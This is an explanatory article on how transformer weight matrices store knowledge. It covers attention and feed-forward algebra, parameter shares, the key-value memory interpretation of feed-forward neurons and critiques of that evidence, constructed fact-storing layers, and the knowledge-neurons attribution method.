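# What different transformer weight matrices store, and how neuron activations carry meaning

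## The weight matrices of a transformer and the kinds of knowledge they could hold

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens (words, parts of words, and punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It stores what it learns from its training text in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the architecture in 2017, and all modern large language models are based on it (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

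A transformer's weights are arranged in large rectangular arrays called matrices. The same few types of matrix recur across its layers, and each type may hold different things. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) report in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* that most studies conclude that the attention matrices mix information from different tokens, while the feed-forward matrices store knowledge from the training data. They also cite work by Kobayashi and colleagues in which feed-forward layers help to fit a token to its context, so storing knowledge may not be their only role. A second line of research looks for meaning in the activity of single neurons, and both lines depend on what the matrices compute.

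### One token through a block

Given the text "The capital of Australia is", a transformer first replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers from its embedding matrix. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and every layer adds its output to the stream. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and all the layer outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this fact. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the output embedding matrix, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned the capital of Australia, "Canberra" gets a high score.

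The formulas below write vectors as rows and leave out bias terms and the rescaling (layer normalization) that precedes each layer.

The attention layer is the part of a block that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. For one head, with $x_i$ the residual stream at position $i$:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q \qquad k_j = x_j W_K \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

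An attention head scores every position up to and including the current one by taking the dot product of the current position's query vector with that position's key vector. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average from the head's small width $d_h$, often 64 or 128, to the width of the residual stream. If a head at "is" puts most of its weight on "Australia", it adds a vector to the stream at "is" that it computed mostly from the stream at "Australia".

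The feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP or FFN) processes each position alone. In its older form it has two matrices:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

$W_{in}$ widens the vector from $d$ numbers, usually to $4d$. The function $f$ then acts on each number separately. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and GELU does much the same with a smooth curve. $W_{out}$ brings the result back to width $d$.

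Current models mostly use a gated form with three matrices, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(x W_{gate}) \otimes x W_{up}\big)\, W_{down}$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is another smooth relative of ReLU. Shazeer trained otherwise identical models to fill in missing stretches of text. The log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with this gated form, known as SwiGLU. He had no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU. Most findings about two-matrix layers therefore need rechecking before anyone applies them to a current model.

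### Where the parameters are

In the older form the count is simple. The heads' widths add up to $d$, so the query matrices of all heads together have $d \times d$ weights, and the same goes for keys, values and outputs. That makes $4d^2$ per layer for attention. The two feed-forward matrices have $4d^2$ each, or $8d^2$ together. For $d = 1024$:

| Matrix | Shape | Weights per layer |
|---|---|---|
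| Query (all heads) | $d \times d$ | 1,048,576 |
| Key (all heads) | $d \times d$ | 1,048,576 |
| Value (all heads) | $d \times d$ | 1,048,576 |
| Output (all heads) | $d \times d$ | 1,048,576 |
| Feed-forward input | $d \times 4d$ | 4,194,304 |
| Feed-forward output | $4d \times d$ | 4,194,304 |
| Total | $12d^2$ | 12,582,912 |

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model with these dimensions in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Two-thirds of each layer's weights are feed-forward, which was part of their case for studying this component. Most earlier work had focused on attention instead.

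The one-third/two-thirds split varies with the design. The gated feed-forward layer has three matrices, and Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in his models, to keep the total at $8d^2$. The baseline of Ikeda and colleagues, with $d = 1280$, has a hidden width of 4,480, which brings the total to $10.5d^2$. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. With four query heads to a group, the attention total falls from $4d^2$ to $2.5d^2$.

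Mixture-of-experts models depart furthest from the old split between feed-forward and attention parameters. Each block contains many parallel feed-forward networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion parameters for the larger model, of which 114.71 billion (98%) are feed-forward and 0.96 billion (less than 1%) are attention. The imbalance is much smaller for any one token. The card lists 5.13 billion parameters as active per token, and roughly 3.6 billion of these (70%) are feed-forward. That estimate comes from subtracting attention and the output embedding, which is about 0.58 billion, or half the card's total for the two embedding matrices.

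None of these shares shows where facts are. They show how much room there is.

### Why attention matrices come in pairs

Substituting the definitions of $q$, $k$ and $v$ into the head's formulas gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top} \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

The four matrices now appear only as two products. The query-key product determines which positions a head draws on, and the value-output product determines what it adds to the residual stream from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, so one can study where a head attends without knowing what it copies, and vice versa. Each product is a low-rank $d \times d$ matrix. With $d = 1024$ and heads of width 64, a head can take in at most 64 of the stream's 1,024 independent directions.

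The numbers in a single attention matrix are partly arbitrary. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $M$ leaves the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ unchanged. The numbers in both matrices change, but the model's outputs stay the same. The same freedom exists between the value and output matrices.

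Most current models restrict this freedom on the query-key side because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that scores reflect distance. An exchange between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ must then commute with those rotations. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations still allowed are independent ones within two-dimensional planes, $d_h/2$ of them per head. Plain rescaling is also allowed. Values and outputs keep the full freedom, since position encoding is not applied to them.

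A claim such as "column 12 of the query matrix stores the notion of a country" has no fixed meaning, because column 12 can differ between equivalent copies of a model. But some properties of a single matrix are the same in every equivalent copy, such as the set of residual stream directions to which $W_Q$ responds at all and the set of directions in which $W_O$ can add to the stream.

### The neuron

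The function $f$ prevents such an exchange in feed-forward layers. Suppose two hidden units have the values 3 and −1, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If a quarter-turn rotation first changes the values to 1 and 3, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and undoing the rotation gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. With GELU, the only rearrangement that always preserves the layer's output is reordering the hidden units together with their input and output weights, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains. ReLU also allows a unit's input weights to be doubled if its output weights are halved.

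Each hidden unit therefore has an identity that the attention dimensions lack. A neuron is one such unit: column $n$ of the input matrix together with row $n$ of the output matrix. Write $w^{in}_n$ for the column and $w^{out}_n$ for the row, and the older layer becomes a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_n a_n\, w^{out}_n \qquad a_n = f(x \cdot w^{in}_n)$$

The number $a_n$ is the neuron's activation for a given token in a given text. At $d = 1024$, a neuron has 2,048 weights, and a layer has 4,096 neurons. A claim that a feed-forward layer stores a fact is a claim about some set of its neurons' column-row pairs. Geva and colleagues interpreted each pair as an entry in a key-value memory.

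In the gated form, a neuron has three weight vectors, one each from the gate, up and down matrices. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that this lets a neuron have a strongly negative activation, in which case it subtracts its output vector from the stream. They also point out that flipping the signs of its up and down vectors together doesn't change what the neuron does. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, follow the common convention of counting a neuron as active when its activation is positive. This suits a ReLU layer but is a problem in a gated layer, where the sign of the activation is arbitrary.

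The order of neurons is also arbitrary. Neuron 2,310 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 2,310 in a separately trained model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) argues that lists of "knowledge neurons" by index therefore can't be compared between models until the models' neurons are aligned.

An individually identifiable neuron does not necessarily have a clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes a "privileged basis" because the nonlinearity encourages meaningful features to line up with single neurons during training. Queries, keys, values and the residual stream have no such axes. This alignment is not guaranteed, and the same researchers found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons, though some about 5% of the way through the model often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. One suspected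 cause of this difficulty is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons.

### What "knowledge" covers here

A model has parametric knowledge of a fact if it can state the fact from its weights alone, as when it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". Contextual knowledge is what a model takes from the text it is given. If that text begins with a memo that gives a door code as 4417 and ends with "the door code is", the weights don't contain the answer, but they must provide a way to retrieve it from the memo. Elhage and colleagues identified one such mechanism, induction heads, in small models without feed-forward layers. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They appeared only in models with at least two attention layers. Experimenters can make the two kinds of knowledge conflict, for instance by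 giving a model a text in which Australia has moved its capital to Perth.

A simpler kind of knowledge is which words tend to follow others. "Barack" often precedes "Obama", and a model can use this without representing anything about the man. It can store such statistics outside its attention and feed-forward layers. A transformer with no layers, only an embedding matrix followed by an output embedding matrix, can at best learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues found that the same direct path in larger models often helps with pairs like "Barack Obama".

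Grammar concerns patterns that hold across vocabulary. For example, "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" even if another singular noun replaces "cabinet". Feldhus and Kopf collect reports of attention heads that track syntactic dependencies and subject-verb agreement. Multi-step reasoning combines facts. Completing "The capital of the country with the Great Barrier Reef is" requires one fact to identify Australia and another to identify Canberra. To do this in a single pass, a model must have the first result in the residual stream before the layer that supplies the second. The answer can therefore be wrong even when the weights hold both facts, if the layer that supplies the second fact comes before the layer that supplies the first.

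A single correct completion rarely shows which kind of knowledge produced it. A model might produce "Canberra" because it has stored a fact about Australia or because the words "Australia" and "Canberra" often appear together. Researchers who claim to locate facts need controls that distinguish the two.

### Four kinds of evidence about storage

The most direct approach is to read the weights or the activations. Researchers multiply an internal vector by the output embedding matrix to see which words score highest (vocabulary projection), or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the activations. Elhelo and Geva's MAPS method, described by Feldhus and Kopf, projects a head's weight matrices into the vocabulary and measures how strongly the head maps countries to their capitals. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons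 in 12 models without running any text through them. They found that many neurons in the early-middle layers add more of a direction they respond to, while in later layers the balance shifts towards removing it. Such work shows that a pattern is present in the weights or activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe, for example, can succeed on information that no later layer uses.

Some measurements change when the same function is written with different weights, so they cannot be evidence of what the function contains. For example, researchers often rank attention heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how sharply the error responds to small changes in a head's weights. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied query matrices by a factor and key matrices by its inverse, and the rankings changed even though every prediction stayed the same. In one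 sentiment classifier, the two versions led to pruning choices that differed in four of the 22 heads removed. After pruning, one version scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%.

Intervention experiments test whether a component affects the model's output. In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution, by zeroing or replacing it, and records what the model loses. In causal tracing, the experimenter damages the input and then restores one internal state at a time to see which one brings back the right answer. A clear effect shows that the component matters for the answer on those prompts, but not that the answer was stored there. For example, in the prompt "The capital of Australia is", zeroing the head that carries information from "Australia" to "is" may stop the model from answering "Canberra", even if a feed-forward layer stored the fact and the head only passed it on. A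 null result is also weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, because other components can make up for the loss. Zeroing has the further drawback of giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

Researchers can also retrain a model with some part frozen or missing and see what it still learns. Ikeda and colleagues trained models from scratch with the feed-forward layers removed from some blocks and enlarged in the rest to keep the total number of parameters about the same. When only 10–30% of blocks kept a feed-forward layer, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 1.6% to 19% worse than in the standard design. When 70% of blocks kept one, placed consecutively in the middle of the stack, the models did consistently better than the standard design on multiple tasks. These results are good evidence about what learning requires but poor evidence about where an ordinary model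 stores knowledge, since a network trained without a part may have put the same facts elsewhere.

Moving weights between models tests whether particular matrices are sufficient to supply a piece of knowledge. Suppose an experimenter trains a copy of a model further on new facts, then transplants only the copy's feed-forward matrices into the original. If the original now produces the facts, the changes to those matrices were sufficient, at least in combination with the original's other weights. This result applies only to what the extra training changed, and facts from the first round of training could be stored elsewhere. A failed transplant may mean only that the moved matrices don't work with the recipient's other weights. That risk is greatest between models trained separately, because their heads and neurons come in different orders and their residual streams use different axes. The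 cleanest transplants are therefore between models that share an ancestor.

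## Feed-forward matrices read as key-value memories

Geva and colleagues interpreted the feed-forward layer's sum over neurons as a memory lookup. In this view, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and its output weights are a value that makes certain next words more likely. Later work on how transformers store facts regularly starts from this paper, although the paper's experiments used one small model trained on Wikipedia text and tested patterns of wording and topic more than facts.

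### From a neural memory to a feed-forward layer

The comparison is with the neural memory, a design that Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in 2015. A neural memory is a list of vector pairs $(k_n, v_n)$. Given an input $x$, it computes the dot product of $x$ with every $k_n$, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the $v_n$:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \sum_n p_n\, v_n \qquad p_n = \frac{\exp(x \cdot k_n)}{\sum_m \exp(x \cdot k_m)}$$

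The older, two-matrix feed-forward layer computes $\sum_n f(x \cdot k_n)\, v_n$, where $k_n$ holds the input weights of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ holds its output weights. It differs from the neural memory only in using $f$ instead of a softmax. Because softmax weights sum to one, a strong match with one key lowers the weights of all the others. If $f$ is ReLU, many memories can be strongly active at once, or none.

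Sukhbaatar and colleagues had noticed the resemblance by 2019 and built a working model that moved the feed-forward parameters into attention as extra memory cells. Their work did not establish what the memories of an ordinary transformer contain. We can't determine this from the algebra, because it holds for any network of this shape, including one with random weights. The word "memory" is informative only if the keys match recognizable patterns and the values raise the probability of words that fit those patterns.

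### A layer with three neurons

This example uses invented numbers and patterns. The layer has three neurons, the residual stream has width 2, and the vocabulary has four words. The text so far is "She poured a cup of", and the layer's input at "of" is $x = (1, 2)$.

| Neuron | Pattern | Memory key | Dot product with $x$ | Activation (ReLU) | Memory value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text ends in "cup of" | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) |
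| 2 | someone is pouring | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | the weather | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, −1) |

The layer's output is $2 \cdot (1,0) + 1 \cdot (0,1) + 0 \cdot (-1,-1) = (2, 1)$. Vocabulary projection shows which words this vector favours. Let the output embeddings be (3, −1) for "sugar", (−1, 3) for "water", (2, 2) for "tea" and (−2, −2) for "rain". The dot products are then:

| | sugar | water | tea | rain |
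|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory value 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Memory value 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Memory value 3 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Layer output | 5 | 1 | 6 | −6 |

The top word is "sugar" for memory value 1 and "water" for memory value 2, but "tea" for their weighted sum. A neural memory with a softmax would have given the three pairs weights of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the weather memory would also have contributed a little.

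### What the memory keys match

Geva and colleagues examined a model with 247 million parameters and 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers. It was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They sampled ten memory keys per layer, or 160 of the model's 65,536. For each key, they computed the corresponding neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

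The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1–9 and semantic ones in layers 10–16. For example, the top prefixes of one key in layer 1 all ended in "substitutes". A key in layer 6 combined both kinds, with prefixes about the military that ended in "base" or "bases". The prefixes of a key in layer 16 were about television shows but had no wording in common.

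One key in layer 5 responded to a shallow pattern, the word "press" in either of two senses. Most of its top prefixes ended in that word, whether a player was about to press a button or a coach was about to meet the press.

In a second experiment, which did not depend on human labels, the researchers deleted the first, the last or a random token from the top 50 prefixes for each of 1,600 keys and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed it more than deleting the first. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if the keys there depend less on exact wording.

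### What the memory values predict

Geva and colleagues projected the values onto the vocabulary and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The probabilities mean little because the activation rescales the memory value each time, but any positive activation leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. The method assumes that every layer represents words along the same directions as the final layer, an assumption the researchers themselves called naive.

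"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" then compares the top word of each memory value with the next word in the training example that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1–10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 words.

Of the 100 memory values with the most confident predictions, 97 were in layers 11–16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted word was the actual next word in at least one of the key's top 50 examples. One value in layer 15 predicted "part", which was correct in 92% of its key's top 50 examples, such as "owing in large part". Another predicted "line" and was correct in 84%, as in "ship of the line". These examples are set phrases, more like "Barack Obama" than a fact such as the capital of Australia.

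### How the memories combine

A single memory rarely determines the prediction. On 4,000 prefixes from text the model had not seen in training, 10–50% of the neurons in a layer were active at once, or roughly 400 to 2,000 memories. In at least 68% of cases in every layer, the layer's top output word was not the top word of any of its 4,096 memory values, as with "tea" in the small example.

When a memory's prediction did match its layer's, the predicted word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggested that single neurons may store very common patterns whole, while other predictions require combining several neurons.

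The same kind of mixing happens between layers. Projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary showed that about a third of the model's final predictions were already the top word in the bottom few layers, and the share rose quickly from layer 10 on. A feed-forward layer usually left the stream's top word unchanged, even when the layer's own output ranked a different word first. When the top word did change, it rarely changed to the layer's top word. More often, it changed to a word that neither the stream nor the layer's output had ranked first. The researchers conjectured that feed-forward layers might work partly by veto, lowering the current top word's score so that another word can replace it.

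### Weak points in the evidence

Only one student labelled each key, so nobody knows how often two students would have agreed. People are also good at finding patterns in any list of 25 texts, and the experiment had no control, such as a list of the prefixes that best match a random direction.

The choice of prefixes is a bigger problem. If 10–50% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical prefix, an average neuron is active on 10–50% of prefixes, which is at least ten million in a training text of over 100 million tokens. The students saw only 25 of these, all among the ones that activated the neuron most strongly. A neuron whose strongest examples all end in "press" could also respond moderately to many other things, and these moderate activations make up most of what the layer adds to the residual stream. The labels describe what activates a neuron most strongly, which may be a poor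 guide to what it usually does.

Even in the best layer, the top word matched the next word in the key's best example for fewer than 4% of memory values. The chance level is also too easy to beat, because it assumes that every word in the vocabulary is equally likely to be guessed. Always guessing "the" would be right several percent of the time in ordinary English. A stricter control would pair each memory value with the next word from another neuron's example, but Geva and colleagues reported no such comparison. Chance can hardly explain a value that correctly predicts "part" in 92% of 50 examples, but the researchers found it by looking among the 100 values with the most confident predictions.

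All the evidence in this study is also correlational, because the researchers did not remove or change a memory to see whether the model's predictions changed.

### Memory values that promote concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) addressed several of these gaps in a follow-up study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They examined whether a memory value favours a group of related words rather than a single next word. They sampled ten memory values per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2, a 12-layer OpenAI model. Graduate students then noted any pattern shared by at least four of each value's top 30 words.

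This time the students also labelled the top words of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, as a control. In the Wikipedia model, they assigned 55.1% of the top words of real memory values to some concept, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. The control scores show how readily people find patterns in noise, though in the Wikipedia model the only patterns they found in the random vectors were groups of names. The top words of one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Those of another included "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

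Concepts appeared in all layers, whereas the first study's next-word matches appeared only near the top. A memory value in a lower layer may therefore favour a recognizable group of words without predicting the next word. Whole-layer outputs were much harder to interpret than single values. Excluding stop words and punctuation, the students matched only 19.7% of those outputs' top words to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2. The researchers acknowledged that their method would miss any meanings that values have only in combination.

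They also tested the veto conjecture on the Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2. They collected cases where a feed-forward layer lifted the model's eventual answer to first place and cases where it dropped the leading word, and measured how much the ten largest contributions from single neurons raised or lowered that word's score. In GPT-2, the largest increase from a single neuron averaged 8.5 for words that rose to first place and 4.0 for words that lost it. The average contribution to the losing words' scores was only 0.1. These words mostly lost first place because other words overtook them, which counts against the veto conjecture. In the last few layers, however, some contributions lowered scores sharply. The researchers traced these extreme contributions to under 2% of the memory values, some of which promote rare words and others very common ones.

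One experiment tested whether the values affect what the model writes. The researchers searched GPT-2's memory values for ones whose top words were consistently positive, such as "safe" and "thank", chose ten by hand, and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When an automatic toxicity scorer chose the ten values, the share fell only to 52.7%. The words that a memory value favours can therefore give some indication of its effect on the output. But holding an activation at 3 on every token is very different from normal operation, and the experiment did not test whether the memory keys activate these neurons in appropriate contexts.

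### What gating changes

Both studies used models with the two-matrix layer. In the gated layer of current models, a neuron's row of $W_{down}$ is still the memory value, but the memory key is a pair of vectors, the gate vector and the up vector. The activation is large only when the input has a large positive dot product with the gate vector and a large dot product, positive or negative, with the up vector.

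The sign of a neuron's activation determines which words in its vocabulary projection it raises and which it lowers. Suppose neuron 1 in the small example is gated, with dot products of 2 for the gate and −1 for the up vector. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × (−1) = −1.76. The neuron now lowers "sugar" by 5.3 and raises "rain" by 3.5, because "rain" has a negative score in the projection of its memory value, the lowest of any word. A list of a gated neuron's top words is therefore incomplete, since the lowest-ranked words can matter as much.

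Anyone repeating the 2020 experiment on a current model would need to collect the prefixes with the highest and lowest activations for each neuron. They would also need a new way to count active memories. ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, but Swish almost never does, so nearly every gated neuron contributes at least slightly on every token.

### Layers that people have built to store facts

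One way to test the memory view is to inspect a trained layer and see what its neurons respond to. Another is to build a feed-forward layer that stores known facts, then study how it works and how large it has to be.

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, added 3,072 neurons to the last feed-forward layer of T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. They froze the rest of the model and trained only the new neurons to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia text. With the new neurons, the fine-tuned model's average score on three sets of factual questions rose from 20.0 to 23.2. The new neurons closely resembled the memories Geva described. Of 100 sampled memory values, 85 had an entity name or a date as their top word. Of 100 sampled keys, 78 responded most to questions that shared a theme, such as which school a celebrity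 attended.

To change an answer, Dai and colleagues took the most active new neuron and adjusted its memory value by adding a small multiple of the difference between the new answer's output embedding and the old answer's. At one setting, this changed 98.5% of 67 answers as intended and altered 2.7% of the answers to other questions. This is weaker evidence of storage than it seems, because moving the memory value of any strongly active neuron in the last layer towards a word's output embedding raises that word's score, whether or not the neuron held the old answer.

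When a network's design is fully explicit, we know where its facts are stored. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) gave every subject, relation and answer its own vector at right angles to all the others, and gave each subject-answer pair three neurons. The first neuron's key is the sum of the subject's vector and the vectors of all relations that link the pair, and its value is the answer's vector. The other two neurons recover a missing relation or subject in the same way.

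Suppose the input is "Australia" plus "capital". The neuron for Australia and Canberra matches both parts, so its dot product is 2. The neuron for Australia and Paris matches only "Australia", and the neuron for France and Paris matches only "capital", so each gets 1. Without a nonlinearity, the two Paris neurons would add up to 2, and Paris would tie with Canberra. Huang and colleagues used an activation function that squares its input, which gives Canberra 4 and Paris 1 + 1 = 2.

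This is almost a literal lookup table, with three neurons for every possible pairing of a subject with an answer. With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and ten relations, it takes 3 million neurons to store 10,000 facts. The vectors must all be at right angles to each other, which requires about 2,000 dimensions, so the layer has roughly 12 billion weights.

That is wasteful. Choosing one of 1,000 answers takes about 10 bits, so doing it 10,000 times takes about 100,000 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that trained transformers store about 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter, depending on the study. At 2 bits per parameter, 50,000 parameters would be enough to store all 10,000 choices.

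### Facts spread over many neurons

Designs that need fewer parameters per fact do not assign each fact its own neuron. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built layers from an encoder that maps each input to a compressed version of its answer and a linear decoder that expands it. These layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the best earlier construction.

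Much of the same group went further with the gated layer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, started from random gate and up matrices and wrote the facts only into the down matrix. Let fact $i$ link an input vector $s_i$ to an answer vector $t_i$, and let $\phi(x) = (x W_{gate}) \otimes (x W_{up})$ be the vector of activations, without Swish. The down matrix is the sum of the products $\phi(s_i)^{\top} t_i$ over all facts, which makes the layer

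$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \big(\phi(x) \cdot \phi(s_i)\big)\, t_i$$

This is again a weighted sum over memories, but each memory is now a fact instead of a neuron. An input equal to $s_i$ gives fact $i$ a large weight and the other facts small, nearly random weights. Each neuron's output weights mix the answers to all the facts, so projecting one neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary would show nothing useful.

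For $F$ facts with evenly spread input and answer vectors, this layer needs on the order of $F \log F$ parameters, which matches the counting argument up to a constant factor. Garcia and colleagues note that storing facts in individual neurons scales worse. They also prove that any gated layer can be rewritten as a memory over example inputs. This identity, like the sum over neurons, holds whatever the layer has learned, so it can't show which facts the layer stores.

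A layer can store every fact correctly on its own and still fail inside a transformer. Attention passes it a noisy version of the input, so the correct answer must lead the runner-up by enough to stay ahead despite the noise. Garcia and colleagues confirmed this in one-layer transformers. They trained one of these to use a frozen layer of book-author facts, then replaced that layer with one in which 10% of the facts had changed. This scored 0.999 for correct edits without side effects, while the best method that adjusts existing weights scored 0.550. The high score depends on the model's design, which puts all the facts in one replaceable layer.

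Ordinary training still does better than any of these designs. For the same number of facts, the group's most efficient construction needed about 6 to 10 times more parameters than a layer trained by gradient descent. The constructions show that the number of facts a feed-forward layer stores can grow with its parameter count at close to the best possible rate, but trained layers save further parameters in some way that the constructions don't reproduce.

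### Facts in the embeddings instead

A feed-forward layer can also help recall facts without storing them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, compared a lookup table with a design that stores the facts in the subject embeddings. The embedding of "Australia" would contain one block of numbers for its capital, another for its currency, and so on. The feed-forward layer uses the relation in the text to let through only the matching block.

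| Design | Where the facts are | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pair per neuron, Huang and colleagues | single neurons | 3 × subjects × answers neurons |
| Lookup table, Ravfogel and colleagues | neurons for each subject and relation | neurons in proportion to subjects × relations |
| Shared gated layer, Garcia and colleagues | all neurons of the layer | about $F \log F$ weights for $F$ facts |
| Selector, Ravfogel and colleagues | subject embeddings | neurons and embedding width in proportion to relations × log(subjects) |

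With a million subjects and ten relations, the lookup table needs about ten million neurons, while the selector needs embeddings about a thousand dimensions wide. The selector saves little storage overall, because every subject's embedding has to be that wide. But it takes far less computation, because it moves the facts into the embedding table, where the model looks up one row at a time.

Small transformers learned the second design when trained on made-up facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained feed-forward layer and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded an entirely different set of facts. The model answered correctly without retraining, which it would not have done if the layer had stored the original facts.

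Basareh and colleagues searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts, from 45 to 49,920, allowing up to 40,000 passes over the data. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which fits this account. At that rate, the attention and feed-forward weights would eventually be too few to hold all the information, so the learned embeddings must carry a growing share.

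The selector scales poorly on questions that chain several facts. If the model must answer without writing out the intermediate steps, the embedding has to hold the answers to every possible chain. With ten relations, each extra step makes the required embedding ten times wider. A lookup table can handle longer chains by adding layers, with the same number of neurons in each layer.

These results come from toy models in which every subject is a single token. In a real language model, most names span several tokens, so the embedding table has no row for "Great Barrier Reef". Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the equivalent of their subject embeddings could form in the residual stream at intermediate layers. The early feed-forward layers could add the facts about the reef to the residual stream by working as lookup tables.

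## Single neurons tied to single facts

The Neural Knowledge Bank stored facts in neurons added to a model. A year earlier, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues had looked for neurons that already held facts in an ordinary model. They reported finding about four per fact and called them knowledge neurons. Later studies disputed whether these neurons are specific to facts and whether what they hold should be called knowledge.

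### Scoring one neuron

The experiments used BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The version tested has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", BERT assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank.

To score a neuron, the researchers first record its activation at the blank. They then set the activation to zero and raise it back to the recorded value in small steps. At each step they compute the gradient, which is how fast the probability of "Dublin" changes as the activation changes. Write $\bar a_n$ for the recorded activation of neuron $n$, and $P(z)$ for the probability of the right answer when that activation is set to $z$. The score is

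$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = \bar a_n \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\, \bar a_n)}{\partial a_n}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar a_n}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\, \bar a_n\right)}{\partial a_n}$$

The sum on the right is the 20-step approximation the researchers computed. The technique is a form of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017.

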